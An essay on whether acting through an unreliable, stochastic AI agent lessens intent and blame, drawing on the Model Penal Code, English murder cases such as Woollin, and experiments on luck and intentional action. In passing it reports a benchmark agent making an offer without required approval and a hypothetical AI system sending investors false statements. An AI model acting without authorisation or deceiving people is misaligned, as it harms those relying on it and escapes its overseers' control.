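# Harm by Chance: Whether Acting Through an Unreliable AI System Lessens Intent and Blame

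## The question, three test cases and the legal grades of fault

Courts, like people in everyday life, judge a harmful act partly by the state of mind behind it. They blame someone who pushes a stranger down the stairs on purpose more than someone who causes the same injury by bumping into the stranger while reading a text message. Lawyers call the state of mind that a crime requires *mens rea*. Most of the rules about it developed around tools that do roughly what their users expect, such as a hammer.

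Many AI systems may respond differently to the same instruction, doing harmless work the first time and injuring somebody the second. The person who starts the system may know beforehand only that it causes injury in, say, one run out of six. Does this element of chance make that person less responsible for the harm?

That could be a question about intention, namely whether someone who cannot count on a harm intends it less or not at all. It could be about blame, which depends on the person's reasons as well as their state of mind. Or it could be about the law, and whether a court would punish the person less or order them to pay less. Answering one of these questions does not automatically answer the others, but writers on AI and crime often move between them quickly. For example, *Unsettled Law* (2024) argues that neither the developers of a generative model nor its users have "particularized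 knowledge" of what it will produce, and that the model has no intent of its own. Developers and owners might therefore be immune from almost all criminal liability, however harmful the result. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, raises the same concern about developers. But it argues that when a user sets out to commit a crime with AI, the software changes the legal analysis no more than a human accomplice would.

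According to the argument for immunity, a person who cannot predict an AI system's output does not intend the harm it causes, and without that intent is not liable. Either inference could be wrong. A person who cannot foresee the particular output may still know how likely a harmful one is.

### Where the chance comes from

A stochastic system can give different outputs for the same input, so anyone predicting its output can give only a probability. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, contrasts today's stochastic AI systems with the rule-based programs of the twentieth century in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). Programmers wrote the rules for those programs by hand, and the same input produced the same output.

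A language model has no such list of rules. It has learned from a huge body of text to compute how probable each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is after any stretch of writing. Suppose a model is handling a firm's email and has reached a point where "wait" has a probability of 0.7 and "send" a probability of 0.25, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the model compute new probabilities for the next pick. When a setting called temperature is at zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often.

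An AI agent is a model that can also act, for example by sending messages or running programs. It makes many of these draws in one job, and each affects what comes after. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) counted 515 model-task pairs in which the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Small chances of error add up over many steps. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each of twenty steps right, and any error ruins the job, it finishes the job correctly only about 67% of the time (0.98^20).

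Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove this variation. Graphics processors round numbers, the rounding depends on the order of operations, and that order can depend on what else the machine is processing. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on four models and found that computed probabilities shifted noticeably between runs when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, but much less when they were close to 0 or 1. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a related finding from the company Thinking Machines Lab, which attributes most of the variation in commercial services to changing server load. What an agent does for one customer can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service.

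*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents as employees in a simulated working day, on 100 everyday office tasks, three times each. The best model, Astra 6.2, solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once but only 50.0% every time, so on about a third of the tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. In one task, the agent was a television programming director who had to wait for the sales manager's approval before offering an advertiser a replacement slot. It did everything right on one run but made the offer without approval on the other two, and on one of those it then tried to withdraw the offer.

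Randomness inside the system is only one source of an operator's uncertainty. Two agents can both fail one time in six but in different ways. The first fails on every run of one kind of task and never on the other five kinds. The second fails at random on one run in six of every kind. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, observe that an average success rate does not distinguish such agents, and they propose a measure that does. If *p* is the agent's success rate on a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². This is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The first agent scores 1 on every task and the second scores about 0.44.

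The first agent's failures seem random only because the operator doesn't know which kind of task causes them. A few trials of each kind would show which one to avoid. Trials of the second agent would show how often it fails, but not which run will fail. Real agents seem to combine both kinds of failure. In the study by Barres and colleagues, Astra 6.2 passed 68.2% of single runs. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, it would have solved about 97% of them at least once and about 32% every time. The actual figures, 84% and 50%, are closer together, which means that a good part of its success or failure depended on the task, and an operator could have discovered this through trials.

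Some ignorance about how an AI system will behave is harder to remedy. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that has passed a huge number of safety tests and then injures an infant while cleaning. Nobody can work out whether it mistook the child for rubbish or calculated that the house would stay cleaner if the child were incapacitated. Operators create some uncertainty themselves. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) lists ambiguous instructions as a cause of unreliable results, alongside randomness during a run and variation in the agent's strategy.

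Harm can also depend on chance because people respond differently to the same output, even when the software is perfectly predictable. A chatbot could give a thousand users the same answer, and 999 might ignore it while one acts on it and is harmed. In the television example, too, part of the variation may have come from the simulated colleagues, whose words were mostly unscripted.

The line between chance and ignorance is not a deep metaphysical one. Computers usually make their "random" draws with a formula, and someone who knew the formula's starting number and the exact state of the servers could in principle predict the output, much as a good enough physicist could predict a thrown die. No ordinary operator knows these things. When an operator is deciding whether to start the system, chance, ignorance and other people's behaviour may all reduce to a single probability, such as one in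 six. But they differ in how much the operator could have done beforehand to improve on that figure, which matters a good deal to whether the operator was careless.

### The four grades of fault

The most convenient definitions come from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962. The Code is not itself law. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that it is addressed mainly to legislatures and is meant to get them to replace old words like "maliciously", which had no fixed meaning, with four defined terms ranked from most to least culpable. Many legislatures did something similar. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) describes the culpability provisions, centred on section 2.02, as the Code's most significant influence on American criminal law.

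Section 2.02 treats results, conduct and surrounding circumstances separately. Harm is a result, so the part about results applies here. A roofer who needs to get rid of broken tiles can illustrate all four grades of fault.

- **Purpose.** A person causes a result purposely if causing it is their "conscious object". The roofer sees a man he hates on the pavement and throws a tile at him, hoping to hit him.
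- **Knowledge.** A person causes a result knowingly if they are aware that it is "practically certain" to follow from what they do. The roofer tips the whole pile onto a packed pavement. He has nothing against anyone down there and only wants a clear roof, but he is well aware that the tiles will hit somebody.
- **Recklessness.** A person is reckless if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Ignoring the risk must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. The roofer drops tiles into an alley that he knows people use as a short cut, and does not bother to look.
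- **Negligence.** A person is negligent if they should have been aware of such a risk and were not, and if missing it was a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. The roofer drops tiles into the alley without it ever crossing his mind that someone might be walking there, although a school gate opens onto it.

The last two roofers may drop the same tiles into the same alley at the same moment, but only one of them thought of the danger.

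Under the Code, proof of a higher grade of fault also satisfies a requirement for any lower grade, so proof of purpose satisfies a requirement of knowledge, recklessness or negligence. If a crime's definition names no mental state, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness. The Code uses "intentionally" to mean only "purposely", so under the Code the roofer who empties his pile onto the crowd does not intend the injuries. English law uses the word more broadly, and can treat some results as intended if the person foresaw them as virtually certain but did not want them.

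The Code also sets different standards for knowing a fact and knowing a result. A person knows a fact if they are aware of a "high probability" that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. To know a future result, they must be aware that it is practically certain. Under the Code, an engineer may therefore know that an AI model has a dangerous flaw without knowing that today's run will hurt anyone.

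An example from the Law Commission shows that the grades of fault can be hard to apply to AI. A company leaves all its correspondence with investors to an AI system, which learns that false statements sell more investments. No employee reads the messages before they go out. In English law it is an offence to induce investment agreements by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement. The company knew that the system was making statements, but not that it was making any particular one, so knowledge is hard to prove. Recklessness requires that the company was aware of a risk of false statements and unreasonably took it, but thorough testing might have made the risk look remote. If the prosecution can prove neither, nobody has committed the offence, even though investors acted on false statements.

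### Culpability and liability

The four grades are a legal measure of culpability, which is how much blame a person deserves for an act, given their state of mind and reasons. Liability means being answerable in law, through punishment or damages, and a person can be liable with little or no culpability.

Criminal law sometimes allows conviction without proof of fault. Section 2.05 of the *Model Penal Code* lifts the usual fault requirements for most violations, its term for minor offences, and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose absolute liability. New Hampshire's *General Requirements of Culpability*, a statute that adopts the four grades, also allows conviction for a violation "without regard to such culpability".

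Private law, which deals with claims for compensation, goes further. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers with government backing, published a legal statement called *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary, the statement concludes that a hospital trust using another company's diagnostic software could be liable for a fault in it even after taking all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. On any ordinary view, that trust has done nothing blameworthy. The statement covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately, so it does not address someone who turns an AI agent on an enemy.

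A person can also deserve blame without being liable. Under section 2.01 of the Code, failing to act is a crime only if some law created a duty to act. A strong swimmer who watches a stranger drown, and could easily have helped, may deserve severe blame but have committed no offence. So an acquittal does not by itself show that the operator of an AI system was blameless, and a large award of damages does not show that anyone behaved badly. The Law Commission notes that "liability gaps", its term for harms that no person is liable for, already exist without AI, and that whether one needs filling depends on the purpose of liability in that area of law.

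### Three test cases

Chance enters differently in each of three imaginary cases. In all three, the harm is a serious physical injury, and the person or company knows the odds.

**Case A.** A woman wants to injure a particular man. She launches an AI agent to do this, knowing from earlier trials that it succeeds in one run in six. She runs it once. The chance lies in the system, because the same instruction with the same victim may or may not lead to an injury.

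**Case B.** A landlord puts an AI agent in charge of the lifts, doors and heating in a block of flats because it is cheaper than a caretaker. He foresees that it may injure a tenant but does not want it to. His plan succeeds if nobody gets hurt, whereas the plan in case A fails if the man is unhurt. The case does not specify how likely an injury is. The landlord may think the chance is one in a thousand, one in two or 99 in 100, and he switches the system on regardless.

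**Case C.** A company offers an AI service to the public. The service seriously harms a user once in a million uses, and people use it ten million times, so the company should expect about ten injuries. It doesn't want any of them and cannot predict who will be hurt. Any single user runs a risk that most people would readily accept. The chance might come from the model's random draws, an undiscovered flaw, or the users themselves, a very few of whom react badly to an answer that helps everyone else. In Just Security's terms, the company is an "operator" if it built the model and an "integrator" if it put someone else's model into its service, while the woman in case A is a user.

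## Intending a result that is unlikely to happen

Philosophers debated the odds in case A decades before AI agents were available. Futility Closet's *Bang!* reprints one version of the problem, from *Bad Acts and Guilty Minds* (1987) by the criminal law scholar Leo Katz. Brown hopes to throw a six in a game of dice and throws one. He also puts his last cartridge into a six-chambered revolver, spins the chamber while aiming at his enemy Smith, pulls the trigger and kills him. We would say that Brown killed Smith intentionally but not that he threw the six intentionally, even though he hoped for both results and each had a one-in-six chance.

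Ronald Butler put this pair of cases to the readers of the journal *Analysis* in 1977, before Katz used it, as Nadelhoffer recounts in *The Butler problem revisited* (2004). Many of those who replied thought the difference was moral, since killing is wrong and throwing a six is not. Butler answered "Nonsense!", because Brown could just as well have shot a bottle intentionally with the same revolver. The philosopher E. J. Lowe thought that people do describe the two cases differently for moral reasons, but that the cases are parallel and people are wrong to call the killing intentional. If Lowe is right, the woman in case A does not injure her victim intentionally either, even when her agent does exactly what she wanted.

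The puzzle conflates two questions. The first is what Brown intended when he pulled the trigger, and the answer is the same whether the chamber was loaded or empty. The second is whether he intentionally brought about Smith's death, which can be true only if Smith dies. Luck matters much more to the second question than to the first. Philosophers have long disputed how intention and intentional action are related, as Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary note in *Folk psychology and proximal intentions* (2021).

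### Does she have to expect success?

On one view, a person intends a result only if she believes she will bring it about. It sounds odd to say "I intend to be in Leeds by noon, but I probably won't be". If this view is right, the woman in case A does not intend to injure the man, because she thinks the agent will probably fail, though she may hope to injure him and may be trying to.

Donald Davidson described someone who presses hard on a page, intending to make ten legible carbon copies, with no confidence that he is succeeding (quoted in Shepherd and Carter 2023, *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*). Davidson thought that if the person is in fact making ten copies, he is certainly doing it intentionally. Kirley, in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, describes this as the most famous objection to Elizabeth Anscombe's view that people who act intentionally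 know what they are doing.

Anscombe's defenders have two replies. Some say that the copier is too lucky for the success to count as intentional, and that pressing on the page is like buying a lottery ticket. Others say that the knowledge in question is knowledge of an action in progress. Someone can know that she is walking to the station even though something may stop her. Neither reply does much to show that the woman in case A doesn't intend the injury. The copier may have intended to make ten copies even if succeeding was a matter of luck. And if people can know what they are doing while uncertain of the outcome, their uncertainty can hardly rule out intending that outcome.

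Michael Bratman, who studies intentions as parts of plans, has a weaker requirement. He thinks it is irrational to intend something you believe you will not do, but not to intend something you are unsure you will manage. A man can intend to stop at a bookshop on his way home while knowing that he is absent-minded and may go straight past. The woman thinks the odds are five to one against injuring her victim, but she has not ruled it out, just as someone who takes an umbrella because there is a one-in-six chance of rain has not concluded that the day will be dry. If she has also arranged an alibi for that evening, she is already planning for success.

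Richard Holton argues that an intention can be partial, by which he means that the person has another plan running alongside it for the same end. If the woman launches the agent and also means to hire a thug in case it fails, her intention to injure the man with the agent is partial. If the agent is her only plan, she has a full intention, not one-sixth of one, however poor her chances.

A strict belief requirement also has an awkward consequence when someone plans several attempts. Suppose the woman decides to run the agent until it works or she has used up a fixed number of runs, and each run has an independent one-in-six chance of injuring the man. With three runs, her chance of injuring him is about 42% (1 − (5/6)³). With four, it is about 52%. If intending a result means thinking it more likely than not, she does not intend the injury when she plans three runs but does when she plans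 four. Yet her attitude to the man and what she wants to happen to him are the same in both plans. The extra run makes the injury more likely, but it is hard to see how it could give her an intention she lacked before.

### The test of failure

In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, argues that to intend a result, a person need only believe that there is some chance of success. He can fire at a distant target intending to hit it while thinking that he will probably miss. If he is sure that the target is out of range, he cannot intend to hit it, even if he is wrong and the bullet hits. The real odds don't matter, so someone who pulls the trigger of an unloaded gun, believing it loaded, intends to shoot.

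Duff proposes a "test of failure" to separate what people intend from what they merely foresee. On this test, people intend an expected result if they would think their action had failed without it. Suppose a teacher gives a student a fail grade, expecting it to hurt her and rather pleased about it, because she has annoyed him all term. He intended to hurt her if, when she shrugs it off, he feels that his action has failed, but not if he thinks he has still done what he set out to do, which was to mark the essay fairly.

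The test has to use the person's beliefs at the time of acting. A fraudster sends Pat a begging letter in the name of a poor widow. Pat sees through it and sends money anyway. The fraudster still intended to deceive her, because when he posted the letter he believed that he would get nothing unless he did.

Duff's example of a surgeon shows that intention depends little on the odds. She performs an operation that is her patient's only chance of survival, knowing that it will probably kill him. If he dies, she has not killed him intentionally, because she operated to prevent his death. Her patient is far more likely to die than the man in case A is to get hurt. Yet the surgeon fails if her patient dies, while the woman in case A fails if the man is unhurt. By this test, the woman intends the injury and the surgeon does not intend the death, which is surely correct.

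It is harder to explain why the woman would choose such a poor weapon. Duff says that someone who acts in order to bring about a result would switch to a much more effective method if they saw one, unless they had another reason not to. His example is a gunman who wants to kill without getting caught. The gunman shoots from 200 yards, although he would be more likely to hit from close range, because he would probably get caught there. The woman may accept one-in-six odds for the same reason, since an AI agent hides her part in the crime. But if she turned down a reliable method that was just as safe for her, her choice would need another explanation. Perhaps she mostly wanted to frighten him, or to leave his fate to chance.

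Davies argues in *Killing People Intentionally, by Chance* (1981) that wanting a result without having control over it does not amount to intending it. If Brown wants to kill Smith only in this particular game of Russian roulette, and not at any other time or by any other means, he intends only "to have a shot at it". Otherwise, Davies suggests, he would simply have shot Smith without spinning the barrel. The killing is intentional only if Brown has a general intention to kill Smith and the game is one suitable opportunity. Someone who runs the agent once, fails, and starts looking for a better method would meet this condition, but someone who loses all interest in the man after one run might not.

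Control is also a problem for Duff, who says that a dice-player cannot intend a double six and that a novice at darts cannot intend a triple twenty. He quotes an English judge, Lord Asquith, who held in *Cunliffe v Goodman* that a person does not intend a result if it depends so much on other things that their own will is at most "a minor agency" in producing it. The result in that case was the demolition of a building, which depended on the planning committees' decisions. Duff's remark about dice is hard to reconcile with his own test. If the player needs a double six to win, any other throw is a failure, so the test alone would count the double six as intended.

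The woman in case A differs from the dice-player because she aims at a particular result. Duff excludes the novice at darts partly because he is unlikely to succeed, but also because nothing he does counts as aiming at the triple twenty rather than somewhere near the top of the board. Similarly, the dice-player would make the same throw if he were hoping for a double one. The woman, however, would have typed a different name if she had wanted to injure a different man. She chooses her target, and chance determines only whether the attack succeeds. The same is true of Brown when he points his revolver at Smith.

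### When the lucky shot lands

If the agent succeeds and the man is in hospital, it is a further question whether she injured him intentionally. *Luck and intentional action* (Quillien, 2026) shows why with two marksmen. Jake is an expert who aims at a target and hits it. Mike is a beginner. His hands slip and his shot goes wild, but by extraordinary luck his bullet lands in the same place. Both men wanted to hit the target and pulled the trigger in order to do so. Most people say that Jake hit it intentionally but are reluctant to say the same of Mike. Since the two men had the same goal, people must be responding to how the success came about.

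Alfred Mele and Paul Moser argued in 1994 that intentional action requires skill, and other philosophers have said it requires control. Skill and control do not have to mean a high rate of success. Shepherd and Carter point to the baseball player Albert Pujols, who batted .359 in 2003, when the major-league average was .263. He failed nearly two-thirds of the time, but they think he got many of his hits intentionally, because training and talent explain why he got so many. They are less willing to say this about a golfer's hole-in-one, which even a professional makes only about once in 3,000 tries.

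The woman's one-in-six chance is not so far below Pujols's batting average. But he swings the bat himself, whereas nothing she does during the run improves her chances. If intentional action requires that sort of control, she did not injure the man intentionally, even though she injured him because she wanted to and by a method she chose for the purpose.

Ordinary speakers mostly disagree. Nadelhoffer gave undergraduates short stories about Brown, and 40 students answered each question below. One story replaces Smith with a paper target. In another, a camera pointed at a table will set off a bomb in Smith's building if Brown's die lands on six.

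| Story | Did Brown do this intentionally? | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Revolver aimed at Smith | Kill Smith | 92.5% |
| Revolver aimed at a paper target | Hit the bull's-eye | 75% |
| Ordinary dice game | Throw a six | 10% |
| Ordinary dice game | Win the game | 62.5% |
| Die that sets off a bomb | Throw a six | 55% |
| Die that sets off a bomb | Kill Smith | 87.5% |

The odds are one in six in every row, but the share answering "intentionally" ranges from 10% to 92.5%. Part of the difference arises because Butler compared throwing a six, which is only a means of winning the game, with killing Smith, which is the whole point of firing the revolver. Mele and Steven Sverdlik had suggested comparing the killing with winning the game instead, which removes much of the gap. Morality accounts for some of the rest, since students were over five times as likely to say that Brown threw the six intentionally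 when it killed somebody.

Mele suspected that people call such acts intentional because they assume that anything blameworthy must be. Nadelhoffer tested this by first giving 40 other students a story about a drunk driver who kills a family of five. They rated his blame at 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 6, but 92% said that he did not kill the family intentionally, so they could blame someone for an act without calling it intentional. When the same students then read about the bomb, 47.5% still said that Brown threw the six intentionally. The groups of students were small, and they could only answer yes or no. But when Brown set out to kill Smith and succeeded against the odds, about nine in ten called it intentional, whether he used a gun or a die.

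### Joan's lever

The difference between throwing a six and winning the game is an example of what philosophers now call Kraemer's puzzle, after one of the replies to Butler. In Quillien's version, Joan wants to kill Bill. She has a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random in the room where he is standing. Box eight contains poison and the others are empty. She pulls the lever, box eight opens, and Bill dies. People tend to say that Joan killed Bill intentionally but did not open box eight intentionally. Yet Bill dies if and only if box eight opens, so the two events are equally likely.

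Kraemer's answer was that Joan has more control over the killing because she could have opted out of it. But she could equally have opted out of opening a box. Florian Cova and colleagues suggested in 2012 that people use "intentionally" in two senses, sometimes to mean that she wanted the result and sometimes to mean that she controlled it. They still need to explain why people would switch senses between two questions about the same lever.

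*Probability and intentional action* (Ericson, Denison and colleagues, 2023) gives the best support for the view that odds do matter. It reports five experiments with 1,410 participants in all. In the typical story, a girl wants a particular kind of gumball and gets one from a machine that dispenses them at random. Participants were more willing to say that she got it intentionally when the machine held mostly that kind, and more willing still when she had picked that machine over a worse one. In another version, she wrongly believed that the machine was full of nice gumballs when it held mostly nasty ones. She happened to get a nice one, and most participants denied that she got it intentionally. Ericson and colleagues conclude that people consider whether someone did something to raise the odds of what happened.

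A result isn't intentional just because someone wanted it and it was very likely. If someone buys a lottery ticket wanting to lose, they will almost certainly get what they want, but it seems wrong to say that they lost intentionally. Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, attribute this to a lack of know-how. Nobody knows how to lose a fair lottery, and luck that undermines a person's know-how also makes their success seem less intentional.

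Pavese and Henne (2023), in *The Know-How Solution to Kraemer's Puzzle*, apply the same idea to cases like Joan's. In their first experiment, 843 participants each read one of four harmless stories. In one story, a contestant, Jane, pushes a button that opens one of ten doors at random, hoping for door three, which has a car behind it. Participants rated statements from −50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree). Across the four stories, the average rating was 12.9 for the statement that the person knew how to achieve the end, such as winning the car, and −28.4 for knowing how to bring about the means, such as opening door three. The averages for doing these things intentionally were −11.0 and −28.0. The difference in know-how ratings statistically accounted for the whole difference in intentionality ratings. But even the average for achieving the end intentionally was negative, so participants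 did not, on the whole, consider these harmless lucky wins intentional.

The next two experiments changed what Jane knew. When the button was certain to open door three and Jane knew it, 211 participants rated winning the car and opening the door as about equally intentional, at 43.3 and 44.4. When the button was just as certain to work but Jane didn't know it, the gap returned, and 213 participants gave average ratings of −7.8 for winning the car and −19.5 for opening the door. The true chance was 100% in both experiments, so the difference must have come from her knowledge. In a fourth experiment, with 598 participants, Pavese and Henne randomly varied whether Jane learned about the button. Learning about it closed the gap in know-how, but they found no reliable evidence that it narrowed the gap in intentionality. They later found such an effect with a story about killing.

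Quillien thinks that people call a result intentional if they judge that the person's desire caused it. They judge this partly by imagining how things might have gone differently. If Joan had not wanted to kill Bill, she would have left the lever alone and he would be alive. If she had wanted to open box three instead of box eight, she would have pulled the same lever, and box eight might have opened anyway. So her wish to kill Bill explains his death, but a wish to open box eight does not explain why that box opened. Similarly, in the case of beginner's luck, it is easy to imagine Mike wanting just as badly to hit the target and missing.

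He tested this in three studies, with ratings from 1 to 7. In the first, 198 people read about expert and novice marksmen who were either trying to win a contest or shooting an aunt for her money. Averaged over both settings, participants rated the intentionality of the expert's success at 6.65 and the novice's at 5.19. Skill made much less difference when the target was the aunt. The stories may exaggerate this difference between the settings, since hitting a person is easier than hitting a bull's-eye.

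The second study comes closest to case A. Quillien gave 673 people either a harmless game show story or one in which Joan's lever fires a lethal arrow down one of ten paths, with Bill at the end of path eight. Each participant answered about either the end or the means. The averages for Joan were these:

| What participants rated | Killing Bill | Sending the arrow down path eight |
|---|---|---|
| She did it intentionally | 6.01 | 2.62 |
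| It happened because she wanted it | 5.39 | 2.68 |
| She knows how to do it | 5.01 | 2.13 |

Joan's chance of killing Bill was one in ten, lower than the woman's in case A, yet participants gave an average rating of 6 out of 7 for whether she killed him intentionally. Their ratings of causation predicted their ratings of intentionality better than know-how did. The game show fits Quillien's explanation less well. Participants found winning the car slightly more intentional than drawing the right ball (2.70 against 2.20), but they saw no difference in causation between the two, while know-how did differ.

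His third study tried to separate the two explanations more directly. Liz wants a green gumball and presses the "G" button, either because she knows what it does or by chance. The machine then draws either from the mostly green container, as it should, or, by mistake, from the mostly purple one. She gets a green gumball in every version. If people care whether her wish produced the result, whether the machine works properly should matter more when her wish led her to press "G". The 142 participants' answers fit this prediction, and their causal ratings had the same pattern, but their ratings of know-how did not.

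This favours Quillien's account over the know-how account, though not decisively. His evidence is mostly correlational, and causal ratings accounted for only about half to two-thirds of the effects he studied. "Bill died because Joan wanted to kill him" is also rather close in meaning to "Joan killed Bill intentionally", so the two ratings would rise and fall together whatever the underlying psychology. The choice between the accounts makes little difference for the woman in case A, because she knows a way to injure the man, though an unreliable one, and would never have started the agent if she had not wanted him injured. However, none of these experiments put an AI system between the person and the harm, and people may assign blame differently when someone delegates to a machine.

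### Do low odds weaken the intention?

Someone defending the woman might argue as follows:

1. She believes that the man will probably not be hurt.
2. People do not intend results that they believe to be unlikely.
3. If he is hurt, that will be a matter of luck, and people do not bring about lucky results intentionally.
4. She therefore deserves less blame than someone who uses a reliable weapon for the same purpose.

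The first premise is true by stipulation. The second is false if Duff is right, and Bratman's weaker requirement does not support it either. Even if we accept it, the woman is still trying to injure the man, and his injury is still the point of what she is doing. Philosophers who reserve the word "intention" for results that people expect will need another word for her attitude, and they would have to show that this attitude is less bad. The *Model Penal Code* would not help them, because its definition of purpose includes no requirement about how likely a person is to succeed.

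The third premise fairly describes how people talk about bull's-eyes and gumballs, but it fails for Joan and for Brown with his revolver. Even if Lowe is right that ordinary speakers are mistaken about those killings, luck would affect only how we describe the injury, not what the woman intended when she started the agent. She may be liable for an attempt even if the agent does nothing.

Even if all three premises are true, it does not follow that the woman is less to blame. Nadelhoffer's students blamed the drunk driver heavily for deaths that they called unintentional, and her reasons are worse than his, since he was only trying to get home. A one-in-six attack could be a less serious wrong than a near-certain one because it puts the man in less danger, but that would apply equally to somebody who imposed the same risk by accident.

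Part of the argument still holds. If the woman is convinced that the agent cannot hurt anyone, she does not intend an injury by launching it, even if she wishes for one. She may also not intend the way the injury happens. If the agent takes control of the man's garage door and brings it down on him, the door is like box eight, because she injured him intentionally without intentionally bringing the door down.

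Low odds also make intention harder to prove. A person who fires a fully loaded revolver at someone's chest has few innocent explanations, but a person who starts an agent that usually does nothing harmful might have been testing it, trying to scare somebody, or indifferent to what happened. A court would want to know whether she had looked for a better method, why she had rejected it, and what she did when a run failed. In Case A we know what she wanted, but a real prosecutor would have to prove it.

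## Harm foreseen but not wanted: where probability changes the grade of fault

In case A, the odds made little difference to what the woman intended. They matter much more in case B, where the landlord wants to save a caretaker's wages and is not trying to hurt anybody. The law therefore has to grade his fault largely by the harm he foresaw and how likely he thought it was.

Suppose the danger is to one tenant, an old man on the top floor who depends on the lift, and the landlord has a good estimate of the chance that the agent will seriously injure him this winter. (A landlord with thousands of flats could be nearly certain of injuring somebody while each tenant was fairly safe, which raises separate problems.) If the injury happens, lawyers would probably grade the landlord's state of mind like this:

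| Chance he foresees | England | *Model Penal Code* | Germany or South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | Intention, if the jury finds it | Knowledge | Intention |
| 60% | Recklessness | Recklessness, perhaps an extreme form | Intention if he accepts the injury, otherwise negligence |
| 1% | Recklessness if it was unreasonable to run the risk | Recklessness if the risk was substantial and unjustifiable | Intention if he accepts the injury, otherwise negligence at most |

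At 60%, a German court could convict him of an intentional offence and an English court could not.

### Hancock, Nedrick and Woollin

The English rules come from murder trials. A person who kills is guilty of murder if they intended to kill or to cause really serious injury, so in several appeals the courts had to decide whether a killer intended an injury that they foresaw but did not want.

The House of Lords, then the highest court, at first accepted a fairly low probability. In *Hyam* (1975), a woman burned down her romantic rival's house, killing the rival's children. The judge told the jury to convict her of murder if she knew that death or serious injury was highly probable. The Lords upheld the conviction by three to two, but the three judges in the majority gave three different tests, one of which required only that she realised there was "a serious risk". Ten years later, in *Moloney*,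 the Lords said that the probability the defendant foresaw had to be "little short of overwhelming". Unfortunately, they also suggested that judges ask juries whether death or injury was a "natural consequence" of the act, a question that did not mention probability.

That wording led to a successful appeal in *Hancock* (1986). Two striking miners pushed a concrete block off a bridge into the path of a taxi taking another miner to work, and killed the driver. They said they had only wanted to block the road and frighten the passenger. The judge asked the jury whether death or serious injury was a natural consequence and whether the men foresaw it as one, and the jury convicted them of murder. The Court of Appeal substituted manslaughter, and the Lords agreed, because the jury had needed guidance about probability. Lord Scarman explained that the more probable a result is, the more likely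 the defendant foresaw it, and if he foresaw it, the more likely he intended it. He treated probability as evidence of the defendant's state of mind and set no threshold.

The Court of Appeal set a threshold a few months later in *Regina v Ransford Delroy Nedrick* (1986). Nedrick, who had a grudge against a woman, poured paraffin through her letter-box at night and lit it, killing her twelve-year-old son. He told the police that he had only wanted to wake her up and frighten her. The trial judge used the "highly probable" test from *Hyam*, and the jury convicted him of murder. The Court of Appeal substituted a manslaughter conviction and a sentence of fifteen years, although Hyam's murder conviction had stood for almost the same act. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, wrote a model direction under which jurors may not infer intention unless they are sure that death or serious injury was "a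 virtual certainty (barring some unforeseen intervention)" and that the defendant appreciated this.

The House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998) made virtual certainty the settled test. Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious injury. The judge first told the jury to apply the virtual certainty test. The next day he told them that they could convict Woollin of murder if he must have realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they did. The Lords replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter because the second direction had "blurred the line between intention and recklessness".

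A landlord who foresaw a 60% chance of serious injury is therefore not a murderer in England if the old man dies in the lift, and presumably neither is one who foresaw a 90% chance. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech in *Woollin*, knew that the test would let some very dangerous people escape a murder conviction. For example, a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. Lord Steyn thought this tolerable because manslaughter can also carry a life sentence.

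Defendants sometimes meet the test. In *R v Stringer* (2008), a teenager deliberately started a fire in his home while his family were asleep and walked away once it had taken hold. The Court of Appeal thought there was an overwhelming inference that he had realised death or serious injury was virtually certain.

Lord Lane's words about an "unforeseen intervention" do not fit a stochastic system well. They suggest a process that will end in harm unless something outside it gets in the way, as when a passer-by catches the falling baby. An agent that injures the tenant on 95% of runs leaves him unharmed on the other 5% without any intervention, and the landlord foresees that this may happen. His lawyer could argue that the injury was very likely but not virtually certain. That argument might work at 95%, but at 99.9% it would persuade few jurors, because people call things certain on much weaker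 grounds. The older phrase "little short of overwhelming" would be easier to apply, since it refers directly to probability.

### Does foresight amount to intention?

At 99.9%, the landlord meets the English test. Lawyers still disagree about whether meeting it means he intends the injury or only allows a jury to find that he does.

In *Moloney*, Lord Bridge said that foresight belongs to the law of evidence. But he also said that a man who escapes his pursuers by boarding a plane he knows is going to Manchester clearly intends to travel there, even though it is the last place he wants to be. The article *Woollin* interprets him as making an exception, so that foresight is ordinarily just evidence of intention, but a result foreseen as morally certain counts as intended. In the House of Lords case of the same name, Lord Steyn seemed to go further when he said the effect of Lord Lane's direction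 was that a result foreseen as virtually certain "is an intended result". He also changed "infer" to "find", which removes the suggestion that the jury is working out some further fact. Yet he kept the rest of the wording, under which jurors are "not entitled" to find intention unless the test is met. This leaves open whether they ever have to find it.

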